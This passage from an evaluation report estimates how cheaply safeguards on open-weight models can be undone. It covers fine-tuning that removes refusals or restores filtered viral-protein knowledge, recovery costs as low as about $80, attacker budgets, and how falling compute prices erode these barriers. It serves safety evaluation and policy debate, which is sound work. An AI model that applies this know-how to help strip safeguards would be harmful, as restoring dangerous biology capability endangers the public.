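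Another test asked the models to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Recovery took 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters and 4.8–7.1 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues don't claim that a model that does well on either test would help anyone cause harm, and whether it would is unknown. All these compute figures are upper limits, because the team tried only full fine-tuning, with one learning rate. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

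### How the cost grows with size

If recovery cost grows as a power of model size, the exponent is

b = log(ratio of recovery costs) ÷ log(ratio of parameter counts).

An exponent of b = 1 means that every model needs the same number of tokens, so a model with twice the parameters takes twice as much compute to attack. Larger models need more tokens than smaller ones if b is above 1, and fewer if b is below 1.

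From 150 million to 650 million parameters, the exponent is about 1.7 at the middle of the intervals, with a range of 1.5 to 1.9. The larger model needed between 2.3 and 4 times as many tokens. From 650 million to 3 billion, the exponent is about 0.9, with a range of 0.7 to 1.2. The 3-billion model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million one, slightly less than the parameter counts imply, and correcting for this gives an exponent of about 1.0. A constant token count would produce the same exponent, but the interval is wide enough that the token count could have fallen by 25% or risen by 43%.

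The mutation test gives a somewhat higher exponent over the same step, about 1.3 (range 0.9 to 1.6). Two or three points with wide intervals are too few to establish a trend, and forecasts depend heavily on the exponent. For a protein model of 30 billion parameters, an exponent of 1.0 would put the cost at $470–790, while 1.7 would put it at roughly $2,400–4,000. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but the flatter second step is a reason to doubt this.

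Larger filtered models took more tokens to restore partly because the parity threshold was higher for them. They learned faster per fine-tuning step, which on its own would have reduced the tokens needed, but the unfiltered models they had to match were much better. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on the mutation test rose by 0.196, while a filtered model's rose by only 0.071.

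An attacker may need a fixed level of performance rather than parity. A larger filtered model could start closer to that level and reach it in fewer tokens. In the same training runs, tokens to recovery could then rise with model size under a parity threshold and fall under a fixed one, so an evaluator who studies scaling should report both.

### Why two studies disagree about the share of pretraining

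Maiwald and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both express recovery as a share of the original training, but they reach opposite conclusions. Larger protein models need a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while larger language models need a smaller share. Because an attack and the original training use the same number of parameters, a share of tokens is also roughly a share of compute, so the choice of unit can't explain the conflict.

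Much of the difference may come from the total number of training tokens against which recovery is measured. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, from about 1.2 billion tokens for the smallest to about 36 billion for the largest. Because that total grew about thirtyfold, the tokens needed for recovery could grow twentyfold and still be a smaller share of it.

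For example, the table divides the recovery tokens from the protein results by the actual training budget and, separately, by a budget of 20 tokens per parameter, the rule that Rathi and Radford followed.

| Parameters | Share of 315 billion tokens | Share of 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.08–0.12% | 9–13% |
| 650 million | 0.29–0.33% | 7–8% |
| 3 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 1.3–2.2% |

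With the second denominator, the share falls as the models grow, as it does in the language models. The second column is only an illustration, because a protein model with less training would also be easier to restore to parity. At 650 million parameters, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models more than doubled between steps 25,000 and 150,000 of pretraining. The first column only partly supports the claim that the share grows with model size, because the share rises between the first two sizes but the intervals for the last two overlap.

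Other differences could contribute. Rathi and Radford chose the best learning rate for each model, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same one for every size, which may have suited some sizes better than others. The models also learn different material by different methods. To see how much of the disagreement remains, researchers could train each size on both a fixed and a proportional budget, and attack every model with a tuned learning rate. Until then, tokens and FLOPs to recovery are safer to compare than shares of pretraining, because they don't depend on how long the developer chose to train.

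## Reading recovery curves against a stated attacker budget

Comparing two recovery costs shows which safeguard takes more effort to undo, but not whether either would stop anyone. A cost of $79 is an obstacle only to an attacker who can't or won't spend that much. To judge whether a safeguard would stop an attacker, an evaluator has to state who the attacker is and what resources they have, then find the point on the curve that matches those resources.

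### From an attacker to a point on the curve

The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the attacker and the capability they want, which helps to fix the threshold τ and the floor γ.
2. State their money, chips, data, skill and time.
3. Convert these into the unit on the curve's horizontal axis.
4. Read the worst-case curve at that point.
5. Add a margin for attacks that nobody has tested.

Which safeguard looks better can depend on the chosen budget. In the running example, under the first attack alone, an attacker with a budget of 200 steps gets 0.25 from safeguard A and 0.45 from B, so A is better. With 500 steps, the attacker gets 0.65 from A and 0.45 from B, so B is better. When the second attack is included, B is better at both budgets.

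Conversion is harder when an attacker's resources would run out at different points. Suppose an attacker wants to retrain a model with 6.9 billion parameters and has $10,000, two weeks, a rented machine with eight H100 chips, and 50 million tokens of suitable text. Suppose also that training on the same text stops helping after four passes. At the chip speed and price used earlier, each resource allows this much training:

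| Resource (invented) | Chip-hours | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2,500 | 73 billion |
| Two weeks on eight chips | 2,688 | 79 billion |
| 50 million tokens of text, four passes | 7 | 200 million |

The attacker runs out of text before money, so the evaluator should read the curve at 200 million tokens. Doubling the money would change the reading only if the attacker spent it on more text. At the labelling rate assumed earlier, $10,000 would pay experts to sort about 120 million more tokens, and four passes through the larger collection would still cost less than $100 in compute. That would move the reading to almost 700 million tokens. The evaluator should look for the best way to divide the money between text and compute, as an attacker will.

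Skill has no such conversion rate, so an evaluator can instead give two readings, one for an attacker with a working recipe and one for an attacker who chooses the settings badly. The difference can be large, as tests of TAR at different learning rates showed. The first reading is safer to rely on.

The margin for untested attacks has to be a judgement, but past failures suggest its size. The longest attacks in the first TAR paper took about 76 times as many steps as Rosati and colleagues later needed to break the safeguard. This ratio is rough because the two tests used different data and thresholds, but it fits the gap between developers' claims and outside tests in the review by Casper and colleagues. A margin of ten to a hundred therefore seems more realistic than two. In the running example, even a margin of two reverses the choice for the 200-step attacker, because A fails by step 400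 under the first attack.

### Budgets in published documents

Proposed budgets differ by orders of magnitude. In an informal online exchange about a defence tested with a single pass over 10,000 examples, one commenter suggested assuming at least $1 million if the attackers are open-source developers who want a model that no longer refuses. For states and large terrorist groups, the commenter suggested 1–10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. The commenter gave no evidence for either figure, but the percentage has the advantage that it rises with the model's training cost. The largest of the protein models would cost about $19,000 to train at the prices used here, so the attacker's budget would be $190–1,900. Recovery cost at most $79, so that safeguard fails even against the smallest budget in this range.

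OpenAI stated an attacker budget in a study it ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. The study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes a technically skilled attacker who can collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time. The attacker has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better answers, but couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

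Acting as the attacker, the team then rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to solve problems from public question sets, in-house data and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. The resulting model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models compared, though often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison probably overstates its lead.

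A study like this estimates the right-hand end of a recovery curve, where the attacker has spent a great deal, but doesn't measure the cost of recovery. The team plotted one biology score against training steps, not dollars, so the plot doesn't show how far an attacker with $10,000 would get.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) states a budget for a much poorer attacker, a "novice" who has less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the field where the harm would occur, and who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. This one covers an assistant that a company runs on its own servers.

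Both budgets go far beyond the attacks on published curves. If the novice spent all $30,000 on compute, it would buy about 219 billion tokens of training for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, roughly 720 times as many as in the longest attack on the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. A budget of $1 million would buy about 24,000 times as many as in that attack. An evaluator who applied those curves to either budget would have to extrapolate far past the measured data. The $30,000 would also cover training such a model from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter. A budget that couldn't reproduce gpt-oss might be enough to reproduce a small model, so a budget is informative only alongside the model it applies to.

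*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five tiers. The top tier covers operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND built the tiers to plan defences against the theft of model weights, which developers of open-weight models publish. The tiers' budgets therefore aren't estimates of what anyone would spend on retraining.

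Two of RAND's cautions do apply to recovery curves. Each tier contains very different actors, so RAND rates it by its most capable member, and an evaluator should read the curve at the top of the tier's range. RAND also warns that the full cost of developing an attack overstates the cost to a group that already has the tools. A group with idle chips and trained staff pays little for another fine-tuning run, however much it would cost to rent the chips. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five tiers to the protection of research ideas and describes the framework as conditional, not prescriptive. An evaluator can use recovery curves the same way, by reporting what each tier would get from the model and leaving the developer or a regulator to decide which tiers matter.

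The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that developers state what their safeguards must prevent, and adds that it is valuable to include the threat actors and any assumptions. AISI doesn't suggest an attacker budget, so two developers could both follow this advice while one plans for an attacker with $100 and the other for an attacker with $1 million.

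European Commission guidelines from 2025 give a rough test for when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties: the modification must use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. This threshold assigns legal responsibility and is not an attacker budget. It would be a poor way to detect attacks, since restoring the largest protein model took less than half of one percent of its training compute.

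### Counting the attacker's time

Clymer and colleagues go beyond stating a budget and use attacker effort to estimate risk. They propose paying a red team, a group of people who try to get round the safeguards, and plotting how many harmful requests each member gets answered against the time spent. The plot resembles a recovery curve with hours on the horizontal axis.

They then combine expert estimates of p(t), a novice's chance of causing the harm after working for time t, with expert estimates of the distribution of how long novices are willing to keep trying. Averaging p(t) over that distribution, much as in the budget-weighted averages discussed earlier, gives the chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying this by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success gives the annual risk.

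In this calculation, safeguards add a delay. If a novice would make Q requests a day, then r requests take r ÷ Q days without safeguards and r ÷ Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. Novices who persist reach the same chance of success later than they would without safeguards, and some give up before then.

With an open-weight model, the attacker pays for evasion once and then has unrestricted use of the model. If recovery takes R days, the formula becomes

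p with the safeguard after t + R days = p without the safeguard after t days.

Suppose that 50% of novices give up after 30 days, 40% after 90 and 10% after 180. Suppose also that, without a safeguard, the chance of success is zero for the first 14 days and then rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. The table shows how the average changes with R.

| Delay before the model is usable (invented) | Average chance of success |
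|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| 10 hours | 5.5% |
| 2 days | 5.3% |
| 21 days | 3.7% |

The longest *Deep Ignorance* attack would take about ten hours on one chip, which would barely reduce the risk. If the novice also needed three weeks to learn fine-tuning and gather the data, the safeguard would cut the risk by a third. Under these assumptions, nearly all of the protection comes from effort that a curve drawn against compute leaves out. This estimate of the protection is on the high side, because a novice could do other work while learning or decide to keep going for longer.

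Clymer and colleagues warn that their model is simple and its inputs are highly uncertain. It also relies on a hypothetical developer who keeps testing while the assistant is in use, patches weaknesses, bans accounts and, if the risk rises too far, restricts access within a month. Such corrections are impossible after an open release, so a safeguard on an open-weight model has to hold for as long as the model is useful to an attacker.

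### How costs fall after release

A barrier that is high enough on the day of release may be too low a few years later, because computation gets cheaper. To keep an attacker out for a given period, a developer needs

recovery cost today = attacker budget × margin × (yearly fall in cost)^years.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much performance per dollar each year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 4.2 each year. The table applies both rates to a safeguard meant to withstand, for three years, an attacker with a $10,000 budget. It includes no margin for untested attacks. The comparison figure is $80, the rounded upper end of the measured cost of recovery for the largest protein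 model.

| | Costs fall 1.4× a year | Costs fall 4.2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery cost needed today | about $27,000 | about $740,000 |
| Shortfall against $80 | about 340-fold | about 9,300-fold |
| Model size needed if cost grows in proportion to size | 1 trillion parameters | 28 trillion parameters |
| Model size needed if the exponent is 1.7 | 93 billion parameters | 650 billion parameters |

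A tenfold margin for untested attacks would raise the required costs to about $270,000 and $7.4 million.

The higher rate probably overstates how fast the cost of retraining falls. Much of the progress in algorithms comes from better model designs and better ways of training from scratch, and neither changes a model that is already public. The attacker can still benefit from better fine-tuning methods and data, so the true rate is probably above 1.4. The cost is also unlikely to fall smoothly, because a new attack can cut it tenfold in a day.

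It can also fall to zero when someone shares a retrained copy. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have been fine-tuned specifically to remove their safeguards. If a safeguard has to stop everyone, the relevant budget is that of the richest person willing to break it and publish the result. Most of these copies probably undo refusal training, so the number is weak evidence about how many people would bother to restore filtered biology knowledge.

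The last two rows of the table address the objection that the $80 figure comes from a small model. They use the two exponents estimated between successive sizes of the protein models. If the flatter exponent holds, a protein model would need about a trillion parameters before filtering gave even the cheaper kind of protection. If the steeper one holds, fewer than 100 billion would be enough. Nobody has measured either exponent at such sizes, and they may not apply to language models. Changing the assumed model size is therefore the most likely way to overturn the pessimistic result, but there is little evidence for relying on it.

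Proxies are harder to correct for, because the error could be in either direction. For the protein models, recovery does seem to extend beyond one score. Maiwald and colleagues trained the recovered 3-billion-parameter model and the unfiltered one on the same laboratory measurements, and their rank correlations on held-out viral proteins were within 0.001 of each other. The model that was still filtered scored 0.063 lower. An attacker who spent the $80 would therefore get a model about as good for further work as the unfiltered one.

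Practical help with laboratory work may be much harder to obtain. After Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further, it did very well on written biology questions but still fell short of human experts at finding faults in protocols, even though the team had built training data for that task. A threshold set on such a task could take an attacker far more effort to reach than one set on a multiple-choice test, or could be unreachable by fine-tuning.

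The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch limits any barrier, because nobody would pay more to repair a model than to build one. The 3-billion-parameter protein model would cost only about $19,000 to build, so even a perfect safeguard on it couldn't provide the $27,000 barrier in the table. If the cost of building it fell by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would drop below $10,000 in just under two years. If it fell by a factor of 4.2 a year, that would take less than six months. The higher rate is more appropriate here, since someone training from scratch can use the latest methods.

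The ceiling is higher for larger models because they cost more to train. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, has 40 billion parameters and cost an estimated $10 million to train. Building an equivalent would cost less than $100,000 after about three years at the higher rate, or after almost fourteen at the lower one. In practice the ceiling could be lower, because an attacker may need only the harmful part of what a large model can do, or higher, because training from scratch takes more skill than fine-tuning.

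An attacker may also be able to use a different model, so the effort required is that of the easiest of three options: undoing the safeguard, training an equivalent model, or getting the same capability from a model that is already available. On most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before any malicious fine-tuning. As long as that remains true, strengthening the safeguard on gpt-oss alone would add very little protection.

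### The dispute over cost barriers

Critics of these safeguards think the sums are too small to matter. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that copies of a released model spread quickly and that it takes little expertise or money to make one behave in ways its developer didn't intend. For biological weapons, critics can add that anyone who can pay for laboratory work can also pay $80 for fine-tuning, and probably $10,000.

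A safeguard's value depends on how much it adds to the attacker's costs. For a project with a budget of $30,000, an $80 attack adds less than 0.3%. Defenders often reply that laboratory work is itself expensive, which is true, but it costs the same with or without the safeguard and so is a poor argument for having one.

The difficulty of obtaining data is a better argument. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered only some families of viruses out of the training data, a 650-million-parameter model did worse mainly on those families and kept most of its ability on the rest. It had apparently learned about each family largely from that family's own proteins. An attacker without the right data might therefore struggle to restore a capability from related material, which Maiwald and colleagues see as encouraging for controls on data access. Keeping new and especially sensitive data private could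 make filtering more durable, but the many protein sequences already published can't be withdrawn.

Specialist language data may be scarcer than protein sequences. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. They also point out that fine-tuning for ordinary science could produce dangerous abilities as a by-product. A biologist who adapts a filtered model for research and shares the result could therefore undo the safeguard for everyone without meaning to, and an attacker may not have to assemble any data.

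Defenders also point to casual misuse. Someone who would type a harmful request into a downloaded model but never retrain it gets only h(0), the capability at release. Against that person, a safeguard that costs $1 to undo works as well as one that costs $10,000, provided that nobody has shared a retrained copy. This seems the strongest case for a cheap safeguard. Filtering may do better than refusal training if the people who share "uncensored" models mostly want models that comply with requests.

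It does require the safeguard to lower h(0). OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. With refusals removed, the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't been cut this way. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other respects, but it suggests that halving the data created no barrier to an attacker.

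The value of delay depends on what other people do with the time. Clymer and colleagues discuss measures that would make society more resilient, such as using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so that attacks are less likely to succeed or do less damage. A safeguard that holds for two years is worth a good deal if such measures arrive in that time and almost nothing otherwise. The delay also ends early if the next capable model arrives without a safeguard, and Casper describes open-weight models as only a few months behind the best closed ones, with new releases every few weeks.

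The commenter who proposed a budget of 1–10% of training cost saw no promising way to make fine-tuning hard for very rich attackers. One reply was that a safeguard might still help if governments could trace large training runs, because forcing an attacker to spend nearly as much as training from scratch would make the attempt visible. This would require monitoring that doesn't yet exist and stronger safeguards than exist today, and it would work only for models so large that training one is hard to hide.

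### AI help and the cost of skill

If lack of skill is a novice's main barrier, the safeguard weakens as AI systems get better at engineering. In the invented example above, a novice who needed 21 days to learn fine-tuning had a 3.7% chance of success, compared with 5.5% without a safeguard. An AI coding assistant that cut the 21 days to two would raise that chance to 5.3%, removing about nine tenths of the protection. The recovery curve would not change, because it is drawn against steps or FLOPs.

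It is uncertain how close this is to reality. Maiwald and colleagues used language models for coding and debugging in their study, so such help is already ordinary for specialists, who would have managed without it. Their experience is weaker evidence about people who wouldn't know what to ask for. AISI has tested whether leading coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. Those tests are more relevant to the effort of building a model from scratch than to the effort of undoing a safeguard, which is usually easier because the weights and fine-tuning software already exist.

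Companies that host coding assistants could try to detect and refuse this kind of work. This would be difficult because the code for a fine-tuning attack is much the same as the code for adapting a model to a company's documents. The training data is more revealing, but the user doesn't have to show it to the assistant. An attacker could also run an open-weight coding model, which no company monitors.

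AI help is less likely to replace the other skills an attack requires. An assistant that lacks the hazardous knowledge can't check the retrained model's answers, and practical laboratory work is even further from what a coding agent does.

Evaluators could measure how much skill an attack requires instead of guessing. They could give people with no machine-learning experience a coding agent and a model trained on data with some harmless subject filtered out, then record how many hours each person takes to restore the missing knowledge. Repeating the trial with each new generation of agents would show how quickly that time is falling. The hours could then go into the calculation that Clymer and colleagues propose, alongside the amount of compute read from the recovery curve.
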